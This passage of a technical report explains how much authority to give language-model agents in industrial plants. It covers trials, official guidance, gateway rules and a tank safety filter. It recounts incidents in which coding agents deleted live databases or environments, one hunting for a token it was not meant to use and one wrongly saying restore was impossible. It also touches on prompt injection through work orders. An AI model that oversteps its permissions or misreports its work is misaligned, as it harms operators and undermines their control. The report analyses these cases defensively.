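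The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but LatestLY quotes a later post in which he said the restore function did work. An operator who got a similarly wrong answer about a valve might waste the time left before harm occurs looking for another way to stop the water.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. The facts are little disputed, but why the agent did it is less clear. It wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. That explanation is itself generated text, and Anthropic's experience suggests treating it with caution.

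Accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business are disputed. GeekWire cites a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, that engineers let Amazon's Kiro programming agent change a system. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder reports that Kiro had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody else had to review its changes.

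Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage at the cloud business entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

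The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Misconfigured permissions can explain how the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it did, and Amazon's statement doesn't address that decision. Amazon sells such agents, so it has an interest in blaming the settings. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would help with either problem.

Recreating an environment from stored files can be a sensible way to repair software. The nearest equivalent at the tank would be restarting the PLC to clear an error. Depending on the equipment's configuration, the pump might then stop, or it might keep running at its last speed with nothing regulating it.

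In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says the company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It decided to delete a storage volume, which held the live data, then searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file.

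PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses. The Daily WTF quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying the company "had no idea" the token also allowed deletions. In a blog post from the hosting company, Railway, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token covered the customer's whole account and that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately.

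Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. He said the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, so one command removed both. Railway eventually recovered the data, and it says it also keeps disaster backups at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

A plant could make the same mistake if an engineer created a token to let an agent read a tank's level, without realising that the token can also set the flow. Railway's 48-hour delay would be of little use for a pump, because delaying every command would also delay the one that stops an overflow.

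### Agents running processes in trials

Experiments with industrial processes give a better idea of how often agents succeed, because researchers count the failures. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents planned operations for a modular production system. For 50 tasks given in ordinary language, 88% of the plans ran successfully and achieved their objective. At that rate, an agent given five tasks a day would fail about once every 1.7 days. Many failures might only leave a job undone, but at the tank that can mean nobody turns down the pump.

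Joo and Kim's trial on an air-handling plant is the most realistic of these, because the agents worked on commercial equipment that several research groups use every day. The agents brought the controlled value into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs (86%), but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 60% to about 98%.

Ordinary software also strictly limited what the agents could do. It checked every command against a list of permitted settings, a range of values, and limits on how much and how often a setting could change, and it refused 25 of the 61 commands. The refused commands were not necessarily dangerous, because the software also blocked changes that came too soon after the previous one or after a person had adjusted the plant. The result therefore depends on both the agents and the limits, and an agent without the limits might have done much worse.

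*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gave agents the harder job of keeping a simulated acetone plant running after equipment failed. The plant had eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions that the agents could not bypass. In 20 scenarios, one or more faults occurred, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. An agent could respond by, for instance, starting a standby pump or reducing throughput. The researchers counted how often the plant stopped.

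| Arrangement | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with checks on their actions | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without checks | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with checks by fixed rules | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with checks by a language model | 15 |

With checks, agents using the first three models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of an estimated $399,000 loss. Five stops may be close to the best possible result, because the researchers found no single action that would have saved production in four scenarios with failed cooling. For the smallest model, a language-model judge was worse than no check, while fixed rules nearly halved the number of stops.

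Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an agent can identify a fault correctly and still choose an action that hastens a shutdown. A shutdown in this test usually meant that the protection had worked, so the figures measure lost production more than danger. All four AI models were also small by late-2026 standards. One of the checks predicted the outcome of each action with the same model that simulated the plant, which would be impossible at a real plant.

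Results for simulated power grids vary widely. *Grid-Agent* (2025) reports that agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 brought voltages and loads back within their limits in every test case. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, did worse, possibly because it almost never disconnected customers. That reluctance is usually good, but some cases required disconnections to bring the grid back within its limits.

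In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), by contrast, an agent fully repaired the grid in only 17 of 39 scenarios. Its success rate fell from 61.5% on a network with 14 connection points to 23.1% on one with 57. The researchers recalculated the state of the network after each attempt, so an agent got no credit for falsely reporting a repair. The gap between these results and those in *Grid-Agent* shows that a perfect score on one set of tasks reveals little about performance on another. It doesn't show which agent is better, because the tasks were different. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) also scores agents by whether their claims pass a hidden engineering check. In its pilot, agents differed in how reliably they backed up their claims and whether they stopped too early.

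The agent in the smart-grid study also made more tool calls on larger networks, averaging 42.5 compared with 13 on smaller ones. If each call took ten seconds, 42 calls would take seven minutes, while a nearly full tank could overflow in five. *From Detection to Action* (2026) warns that in a process plant even a plausible action can be unsafe if it comes too late.

Laboratories have also let agents operate real instruments. Anthropic is developing the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to control laboratory and factory devices, and has published early results from its partners. At the quantum-computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. That success rate is for the finished controller, not for an agent making each decision. When protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech,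 researchers had to guide Claude to see that the resulting errors had a physical cause and were not software bugs. An agent that makes the same mistake in a plant might keep resending a command to a jammed valve.

### Physical damage in working plants

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a language-model agent physically damaging a working plant while trying to do its job. The Replit, Amazon and PocketOS agents damaged software or data, and Joo and Kim restored their plant's original settings after every run. Claude permanently damaged a controller in Forescout's test, but that controller was on a test bench and the researchers had asked for an attack.

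The lack of a known case of such harm is only weak evidence that these agents are safe, because most agents in industry still only monitor equipment and send notifications. An agent could also cause damage that nobody traces back to it. If a pump burns out after an agent has changed its speed too often, the maintenance team may record the cause as a worn motor, particularly if the SCADA log lists the agent's commands under an engineer's name.

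## Deciding how much authority to give the agent

An agent that an attacker has taken over, or that has misread a sensor, can do only as much damage as its permissions allow. Its authority level describes how far those permissions go, from reading measurements to rewriting a PLC's program. A plant should choose the level separately for each command. For example, it may be safe to let an agent lower a tank's flow but reckless to let it close the outlet valve.

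### The levels and what each one requires

| Authority level | What the plant gains | New harm that becomes possible | What must be in place first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Nothing extra to attack, test or maintain | None | Ordinary automation or staff who can do the job |
| Read | Quick answers from readings, logs and manuals | An attacker obtains plant data, or a report leaves out a warning | A copy of the data outside the control network |
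| Advise | Suggestions that draw on more data than an operator can follow | An operator acts on wrong advice | Operators who can check advice against other readings |
| Propose for approval | Commands that are ready to send | An operator approves a wrong command out of habit | An approver with enough time, knowledge and independent information |
| Change settings within limits | Work continues when no operator is free | A wrong command reaches the pump unseen | Limits outside the model, alarms the agent can't hide, and separate protection |
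| Control continuously | Adjustments too frequent or intricate for people | Nothing regulates the process when the agent stops, and staff lose practice | Ordinary control that takes over at once, and staff who can still run the plant |
| Change control logic | Less programming work | The agent removes a limit, or leaves a fault that appears months later | Tests on a copy, an engineer who loads the program, and a saved earlier version |

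It is sensible to do many jobs without an agent. CISA asks owners to consider whether an established technology meets the need before turning to AI, and ASD's ACSC says that dropping a low-value task may carry less risk than giving it to an agent. Filling the tank to 90 every night takes only a few lines in the PLC's program, which set the flow to 20 and return it to 10 when the level reaches 90. The program runs the same way each time, and a forged work order can't change it. An agent becomes worth considering when the job depends on information that the PLC can't use, such as a maintenance plan.

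An operator who takes the agent's advice has to type the value in, while one who receives a proposal only has to click to send it. Clicking is quicker and prevents typing errors, but it also makes it easier to accept a flow of 70 without thinking.

An agent that changes settings leaves the moment-to-moment control to the PLC. If the agent sets the flow to 20 and then stops responding, the PLC keeps the flow at 20, and someone has until the tank is full to notice. If the agent controls the pump's speed directly, nothing corrects the speed after the agent stops responding. CISA also warns that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment, which matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

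Continuous control by an agent therefore requires a plant that can run without it. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, advises owners to ask what would happen if an AI product disappeared overnight because its supplier had failed. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports a survey by the security training organisation SANS in which only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. A plant that loses only its agent can usually return to ordinary automation, so it may not need to run by hand. But an attack that disables the agent may also disable the SCADA server.

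An agent with permission to change control logic can cancel every other restriction on it, and its changes remain after someone disconnects it. Where AI actively updates control logic, CISA recommends requiring a person to step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state.

These levels refer to what the agent's tools and accounts permit. An agent instructed only to give advice still has the authority to change settings if its account can write setpoints.

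### What the joint guidance says

In December 2025, CISA and its eight partner agencies advised that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants, but they did not define a safety decision. The term could cover only the actions of a protective system, such as the level trip stopping the pump, or any decision that might hurt someone, such as setting a flow of 70 into a nearly full tank. The glossary supports the narrow reading by tying safety to IEC 61508, a standard for protective electronics, but the main text equates safety with physical safety in general, which supports the wide one. A plant can avoid having to choose between these readings by treating a command as a safety decision whenever a wrong one could injure someone before independent protection acts.

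For ordinary control, the same agencies advise owners to limit "active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. Limiting such control still allows some of it. The agencies also ask for a way to return any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual operation, and for performance and safety thresholds that trigger the switch.

ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies are stricter in their guidance of May 2026. They say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Yet their introduction also says that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. An agent that only sorts invoices at a power company could fit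 both statements, but it is hard to see how a mission-critical task could be low-risk. The most likely explanation is that some organisations are already using agents for riskier tasks than the agencies think wise.

The May guidance refers readers to the December document for the governance of AI in plants. Its most useful advice here is to increase an agent's independence in small steps and to revoke access after failures. An agent approved for low-risk tasks should also be unable to move on to riskier ones by itself.

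Both documents are voluntary. The December one states that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary" and that it does not override existing law. The May guidance describes itself as general material and imposes no duties. A later section covers binding rules.

### Two controllers that earned more authority

Keeping a person in the loop takes up operators' time. If an operator needs two minutes to check each of an agent's 50 daily commands, the checks take an hour and forty minutes a day. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes this problem at Google's data centres, where an AI system recommended ways to save energy on cooling. The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked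 whether the system could make the savings without them.

Google then let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how much energy different combinations of actions would use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and picks the combination predicted to use the least energy while staying within safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of limits before carrying them out. Operators can take over at any time, and the cooling then returns smoothly to ordinary rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.

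When Google's system began controlling data centre cooling directly, each unit of cooling used 12% less energy than it had historically. Nine months later, it used about 30% less. Google had deliberately confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The percentages compare the data centres with their own past, so other changes over the same period may account for part of the improvement.

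*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, describes a later and fairer comparison. It reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the researchers alternated between the AI and Trane's existing controller on the live equipment, and the AI kept the buildings comfortable about as reliably as Trane's controller did. The survey classes this work as two field experiments, which are weaker evidence than a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning, because no public first-hand source confirms that the system is more than predictive control.

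The longest record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in a distillation column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not been able to do this, so Yokogawa, which makes plant control systems, trained a controller for the task using reinforcement learning.

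Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how the company gave the AI control in stages. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI on it, and engineers trained it further when they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the AI only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. After that it controlled the valves itself, within fixed limits. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said the AI was "never the only safety barrier". The plant's existing alarms and automatic cut-offs stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

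Yokogawa (2022) announced the first result, a 35-day run in January and February of that year. Nobody had to take over during the run, and all the product met its specification. The trial then continued for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control, and ENEOS formally adopted the system. ENEOS says the system has now run for more than four years without problems attributable to the AI model.

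The operators were less confident at first. In an interview for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it. The column's liquid level stays within 5% of its target.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Yokogawa or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Companies also rarely publicise projects that fail, so nobody can work out a success rate from the announced projects. Even so, a chemical company has relied on the controller for four years, through several maintenance shutdowns, despite having plenty of chances to switch it off.

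### How much of that record applies to language-model agents

The ENEOS controller takes in measurements and outputs the positions of two valves, so it is not open to prompt injection and has no other tools to misuse. Its engineers also decide when its model changes, and can return to the current version if a new one performs poorly. A plant that uses a language model through a cloud service may not be able to do either.

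There is also less evidence for language models than for the ENEOS controller. If that controller acted only as often as the operators had, it made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in its first 35 days. The closest comparison for language models, Joo and Kim's air-handling trial, involved 61 commands. That is far too few to justify leaving the tank to an agent overnight.

ENEOS chose a problem that conventional control had not solved, kept the AI at the advisory level for months, and gave it direct control only inside limits the AI could not change. None of these steps depends on the kind of AI, so this part of the record also applies to language-model agents. The case also weakens the argument that operators must understand every command before a plant accepts it, since the ENEOS operators did not always understand the valve movements and relied on the limits and cut-offs. A language-model agent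 could in principle have the same freedom, but its limits would have to cover everything its tools can do, which is much easier when it controls two valves than when it has access to a SCADA server.

A plant can also get some of the benefit of an agent without leaving a language model in charge. Engineers could have an agent help design a controller for the tank, as QuEra did for its laser, then test the controller and install it with no connection to the agent.

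Purpose-built controllers have spread to larger plants. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, alongside the safety functions of the plant's control system. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. Yokogawa calls these controllers "AI agents", so a manager could easily mistake them for language models.

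### What vendors offer and what plants use

Siemens, one of the largest makers of industrial controllers, sells language-model products and has announced agents that carry out entire processes "without human intervention", while users choose which tasks to delegate (Siemens, 2025). The products in the same announcement are more limited. For example, the assistant for machine operators answers questions about machine data and suggests how to resolve errors.

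The company's engineering products go much further. In April, Siemens (2026) launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC programs, creates operator screens and configures devices, and keeps revising its work until it meets set benchmarks. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* says the agent checks its results before presenting them to an engineer for review.

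So the vendor's most capable agent works on control logic, the subject of the highest authority level, but in engineering software, away from the running process. Its actual authority depends on who loads the finished program into the PLC. Siemens didn't specify this in its launch announcement, and a plant should insist that an engineer does it after testing. If the agent confused litres per second with cubic metres an hour in the tank's program, the error would affect every fill until someone found it.

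Siemens says the agent works two to five times faster than manual methods and raises solution quality by up to 80%, but doesn't explain how it measured either. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in pilots, and the product is available to over 600,000 users of Siemens' engineering platform. Siemens later wrote that more than 100 companies in 19 countries "are using" the agent. These are the same figures as for the pilots, so they aren't evidence of growth. They also don't show how many running controllers contain code that the agent wrote.

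No published survey appears to report what share of plants let an AI agent change settings. The announcement for SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), an October webcast, mentions new survey data and a discussion of cloud AI that can write to control systems, but contains no numbers. In Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026), 58% of 2,000 business and technology leaders said a cyberattack had affected their operations in the past year. Claroty sells protection against such attacks, and the figure doesn't measure how many plants use agents. It does suggest that a plant should choose an agent's authority on the assumption that an intruder may one day share it.

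Krans and Idzikowski, who work in the field, found that most industrial agents still only monitor and notify. They expect agents to make recommendations next, which engineers can test in simulation, and then to act alone in narrow, well-understood processes where errors do little harm. They think real-time changes to control logic are a long way off, and expect people to keep supervising agents in hazardous plants even then.

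Lee, who heads the plant-security company Dragos, gave a more urgent account in September, saying that plants and power grids are moving AI into the control loop and that some early adopters are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. The two accounts are compatible, because Lee is describing the companies furthest ahead. But Lee also reports that boards and investors are pushing for adoption and that this creates pressure to shorten testing. The fact that other companies let their agents do something is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

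### A decision table

ASD's ACSC leaves it to each organisation to match safeguards to an action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table below replaces likelihood with time to harm, because nobody can yet give a trustworthy failure rate for a language-model agent. It compares time to harm with response time, which is how long someone needs to notice a wrong command, understand it and stop its effects. The authority levels in the table are judgements about language-model agents. A purpose-built controller with a record like that of the one at ENEOS may deserve more authority.

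| Worst harm from a wrong command | Can someone undo it? | Time to harm | Highest authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Yes or no | Any | Control continuously |
| Damage or lost service | Yes | Longer than the response time | Change settings within limits |
| Damage or lost service | Yes | Shorter than the response time | Propose for approval |
| Injury, or major or permanent damage | No | Longer than the response time | Change settings within limits if separate protection would also prevent the harm, otherwise propose for approval |
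| Injury, or major or permanent damage | No | Shorter than the response time | Advise |
| Loss of an alarm, a limit or a protective device | Yes or no | Any | None, though the agent may draft a change for an engineer |

Commands that could cause serious harm before anyone can correct them call for the advisory level. The person who sends the command is the only check on it, and someone who has to enter a value is more likely to think about it than someone who clicks a button to approve it. If a process needs such commands faster than a person can give them, ordinary automation should send them.

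Applied to the tank and to the lock on a front door, the table gives these results.

| Command | Worst harm | Time to harm | Highest authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tank's flow between 10 and 20 while it holds less than 90 | Overflow | More than 1 hour | Change settings within limits |
| Set the flow to 70 while the tank holds 95 | Overflow | 5 minutes | Advise |
| Close the outlet valve | Cracked pipe, dirty water, or a fire crew without a supply | Seconds to minutes | Advise |
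| Hide the high-level alarm | An operator misses an overflow | Depends on the flow | None |
| Lock the front door at night | A resident is shut out | Minutes | Change settings within limits |
| Unlock the front door | Burglary or assault | Seconds | Advise |
| Add an entry code | Burglary or assault | Any time until someone deletes the code | None |

Limiting the agent to flows between 10 and 20 helps protect the tank. If the agent leaves the flow at 20 by mistake, an alarm at 91 still gives the operator more than 50 minutes, which is enough to drive to the pumping station if the remote stop fails. A flow of at least 10 keeps the tank from running dry when customers are drawing 10. When a fire crew needs more than 20, an operator has to raise the flow.

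A stuck level sensor would keep the alarm from sounding, so the table also requires separate protection. The level trip provides this if it is independent of both the sensor and the agent. At a water works without such a trip, the agent should only propose flows.

The agent could reasonably have more freedom to lower a flow than to raise it. If it stops the pump by mistake while the tank holds 95, customers still have water for nine and a half hours. But if the plant goes further and relies on the agent to stop the pump before the tank overflows, it has given the agent a safety decision, which CISA and its partners advise against.

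The door lock needs stricter treatment than its size suggests, because a home has no operator on shift. The resident may not respond until the next morning or the end of a two-week holiday, and almost any serious harm would happen before then. The agent can tell the resident that a courier is at the door, and the resident can then unlock it in the lock's own app. For a cleaner who comes every Tuesday, many locks can accept a code that works only on Tuesday mornings, without an agent.

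Locking the door is safer only if people inside can always open it by hand. The agent may then lock it between, say, 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., because a resident it locks out can get a spare key from a neighbour. If the door needs a key or electric power to open from the inside, a wrong command could trap someone in a fire, so the agent should only remind the resident to lock it.

The resident may not be able to apply these answers if the lock and the heater share an account. An agent with access to that account can unlock the door even if the resident only wanted it to adjust the heating. If the manufacturer offers no way to grant access to the heater alone, the agent should have access to neither device.

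## Limiting what the agent can reach and checking its commands

An authority level protects a plant only if something other than the agent enforces it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs such as airline customer service. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed attacks and defences and came to the similar view that agents are safer when the system itself separates reading, deciding and acting. In a plant, that separation starts with the network.

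### Sending readings out of the plant

The agent at the tank needs to read the level, the flow and the position of the outlet valve. Giving it a login on the SCADA server is the easy way to supply these readings, but the login is also a permanent route into the plant for anyone who captures the agent.

CISA and its partners recommend instead that the plant push data out and the agent read a copy. The SCADA server could send the three values every minute to a database in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network between the plant and the offices. The agent can query that database any number of times without sending anything to the SCADA server. If the data continue to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through staging buffers, which are holding areas that the plant audits.

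The strictest way to limit what an agent can reach is a data diode, hardware that passes data in one direction only. Many have a light source on the plant's side and a light detector on the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever software an attacker controls. A firewall is cheaper and more flexible, but people can misconfigure it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* recommends that plants using a firewall start every connection from inside, so that it needs no open port for outsiders to connect to. Replies can still come back over these connections, so this protects less than a diode.

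With one-way transfer, the agent can't request a fresh reading. If the SCADA server polls the sensor once a minute and exports once a minute, a value may be two minutes old. At full flow, the real volume could be two cubic metres higher than the agent's figure. That error is tolerable for planning a fill, but the software that checks the agent's commands should take its readings from inside the plant.

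The copy should contain only what the agent needs, since PLCBench found that extra measurements helped attacking agents. CISA and its partners are most concerned about network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years. A level reading soon goes out of date, although a model trained on such readings may keep traces of them for longer. The copy should also leave out engineers' free-text comments, because they can contain injected instructions.

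A diode at the office boundary does not block other routes into the network. The NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant is part of the network's edge even if the diagrams don't show it, and the tank's pumping station may well have such a link.

### One route in for commands

An agent that only reads or advises needs nothing more. An agent that changes settings also needs a route for its commands. The plant should build exactly one, through a command gateway, which is ordinary, non-AI software that passes, alters or refuses each command by fixed rules.

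Even on this route, the connection can start from inside the plant. The agent leaves a request in a mailbox in the DMZ, and the gateway, on the plant's side, checks the mailbox every few seconds. The request has fixed fields for the tank, the flow and the unit, and no free text. The gateway discards anything that doesn't fit this format, checks the rest and writes the accepted value to the PLC. A few seconds' delay is harmless for a tank that takes at least five minutes to overflow, but it would rule out this design for a robot arm.

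An old PLC can't check who sent a command, so the network must allow only the gateway and the operators' own SCADA server to reach it. The gateway itself needs current software. NCSC advises treating products that no longer receive updates as untrusted and never using them as security controls. It also counts new software on an outdated operating system as outdated, so the old PC in the control cabinet is a poor place to run the gateway.

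The work can also be split between two agents. The first reads work orders and email, and passes on only a target volume and a deadline. The second, which is allowed to request flows, receives those two numbers and the tank's readings. A sentence injected into an email or work order can't reach the second agent, whereas Gemini's calendar agent passed the attacker's text along. A forged work order can still produce a false number, so the gateway has to check the resulting request.

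### Identity and permissions under zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach in which nobody gets access just for being on the network. Systems check identity and circumstances continually, and designers assume that an intruder is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), published with four other US agencies and departments, adapts this approach to industrial plants. It advises against copying office security wholesale, because a check that delays or blocks a control message can cause harm. Much of its advice also suits AI agents, which it doesn't discuss, because an agent may start working for an attacker without anyone noticing.

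The agent first needs its own identity. CISA's AI principles already recommend that plants log an AI system under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. The zero trust guide adds that office and plant identity systems should not connect directly or trust each other. The agent would therefore have an office account and a separate credential that only the gateway accepts, so someone who steals the office password can't send a flow.

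Permissions should also be short-lived. CISA recommends just-in-time access, which gives privileged access only when it is needed and for a limited time. Many plants already do this for vendors' maintenance visits. Filling the tank from 80 to 90 at a flow of 20 takes an hour, so the agent's permission could last 90 minutes and cover only that tank. If the gateway checks the permission at every request, not just at login, an operator can stop the agent's next command by withdrawing the permission.

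Each request should identify the person the agent is acting for. In the earlier case, a trainee with read-only access got the agent to fill the tank. A gateway that checks the trainee's permissions as well as the agent's would block that request, provided the chat software identifies the trainee correctly.

The guide also describes read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, which engineers call tags. The agent should have write permission for only one tag, the flow setpoint, and not for the drive's speed, the alarm limits or the numbers in the gateway's own rules. Many older PLCs can't enforce permissions this fine, so the gateway has to enforce them. ASD's ACSC (2026) also asks for strict privilege controls and strong identity management, but for agents in general.

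Much of what the zero trust guide adds is about keeping the plant running despite its security measures:

- Operators need emergency access that works when the normal login doesn't. At the tank, this means a way to change the flow that bypasses the gateway.
- Each network zone should be able to run by itself. The tank must keep supplying water if the agent, the DMZ and the cloud service all disappear.
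- Digital signatures usually matter more than encryption for control messages. They show who sent a message and that nobody altered it, and an expired certificate need not stop messages that are still readable.
- Changes to security rules should go through the same engineering and safety reviews as changes to equipment, with a backup before and after. Otherwise somebody could raise the agent's limit from 20 to 70 on a busy afternoon.

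Plant networks also carry similar traffic every day, which makes unusual behaviour easier to detect. The guide suggests watching for a machine that communicates too often. If an agent normally sends one flow every six minutes and then sends forty in that time, the change is worth checking, even if every value is permitted.

### A gateway rule for the tank

In the previous section, the agent could only set flows between 10 and 20. Suppose the waterworks wants faster fills before the morning peak and raises the upper limit to 40. Its gateway rule might look like this.

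| Part of the rule | Setting | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One flow in cubic metres an hour, for a named tank; the gateway converts it to the PLC's unit | A 20 that the PLC would read as litres per second |
| Range | 10 to 40 | A flow of 70, or a stopped pump |
| Rate of change | Up by at most 10 every 6 minutes; down at any time | Sudden jumps and rapid switching that wears out the pump |
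| Expiry | Back to 10 after 6 minutes unless the gateway accepts a renewal | An agent that stops responding during a fill |
| Conditions | Level reading less than 2 minutes old, outlet valve open, no operator in manual control, level trip in service | Commands based on old data or sent during repairs |

If the flow is 10 and the agent requests 40, it gets 20 at once, 30 after six minutes and 40 after twelve. The expiry timer has to run in the PLC's program, because if it ran in the gateway and the gateway crashed, nothing would return the flow to 10.

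The gateway should also check the result of each command. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose gripper closes on empty air while every layer of its software reports success. The paper's system for running robots has a separate step that examines the evidence and returns success, failure or a need to replan. At the tank, the gateway can compare the flow meter's reading with the setpoint a minute after the command. If the meter still shows 10, the gateway should send the agent an error, even though the PLC accepted the new setpoint.

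The rule still has a serious gap because no part of it depends on how full the tank is. Suppose the tank contains 80 cubic metres, the flow is already 40 cubic metres an hour, and the agent renews it every six minutes. Every request passes every check, but the tank gains 30 cubic metres an hour and overflows in 40 minutes. Lowering the limit to 20 cubic metres an hour would only extend that to two hours.

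A simple fix is to refuse any flow above 10 once the tank holds 90. A six-minute command that the gateway accepts just before that point adds at most 3 cubic metres, so the tank stops at about 93. This works well for one tank with one maximum flow. But if somebody later raises the maximum to 70, the same threshold lets the tank reach 96. It is safer to calculate the permitted flow from the tank's level.

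### Deriving a safety filter

A safety filter lets a controller's command through if danger would still be avoidable afterwards, and replaces it otherwise. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) divides such a filter into a monitor that assesses each command, a fallback that supplies a safe one, and a rule for choosing between the two commands.

For the tank, engineers first choose a ceiling of 95 cubic metres, which leaves 5 in reserve below the rim. The margin *h* is the room left below that ceiling:

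*h* = 95 − volume

During one time step, the volume rises by (inflow − outflow) × time step, and the margin shrinks by the same amount. The filter allows each step to use at most a fifth of the margin:

(inflow − outflow) × time step ≤ 0.2*h*

With a time step of 0.1 hour, or six minutes, and an outflow of 10, this becomes inflow ≤ 10 + 2*h*.

| Volume | Margin *h* | Highest permitted inflow |
|---|---|---|
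| 80 | 15 | 40 |
| 85 | 10 | 30 |
| 90 | 5 | 20 |
| 92 | 3 | 16 |
| 95 | 0 | 10 |

If the agent requests 40 when the tank holds 92, the gateway sends 16 instead.

At least 80% of the margin between the volume and the limit of 95 remains after each step. A margin of 15 can shrink to 12, then 9.6, then 7.68, but it never reaches zero, so the volume never passes 95. This holds for any sequence of requests, whether they come from a mistake, a poisoned work order or an attacker who controls the agent completely. Control engineers call this type of condition a discrete-time control barrier function.

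The filter can let the tank fill faster than a constant flow of 20 would. If the flow is already at 40, an agent that always requests the permitted maximum takes the tank from 80 to 90 in half an hour, compared with an hour at a constant 20. The factor of 0.2 could be set higher, but with a factor of 1, the pump could run at its full 70 until the tank held 89, and the tank could reach the ceiling six minutes later, leaving little time to correct an error.

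The guarantee holds only if the gateway repeats the calculation every six minutes, the pump delivers the flow it is set to, and the outflow figure is correct. The first condition is why each setpoint must expire. If someone closes the outlet valve when the tank holds 95 and the inflow is 10, the tank rises to 96 before the next check. The reserve has room for that, but the gateway must then be allowed to stop the pump, even though the agent itself can't set a flow below 10.

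A more cautious filter is designed as if no water leaves the tank, so the limit is 2*h*, or 30 at a volume of 80 and 10 at a volume of 90. While customers draw 10, the volume gets within about one cubic metre of 90 in an hour and levels off at 90. If the valve closes, the volume still can't pass 95. For this tank, the extra protection seems well worth the slower fill.

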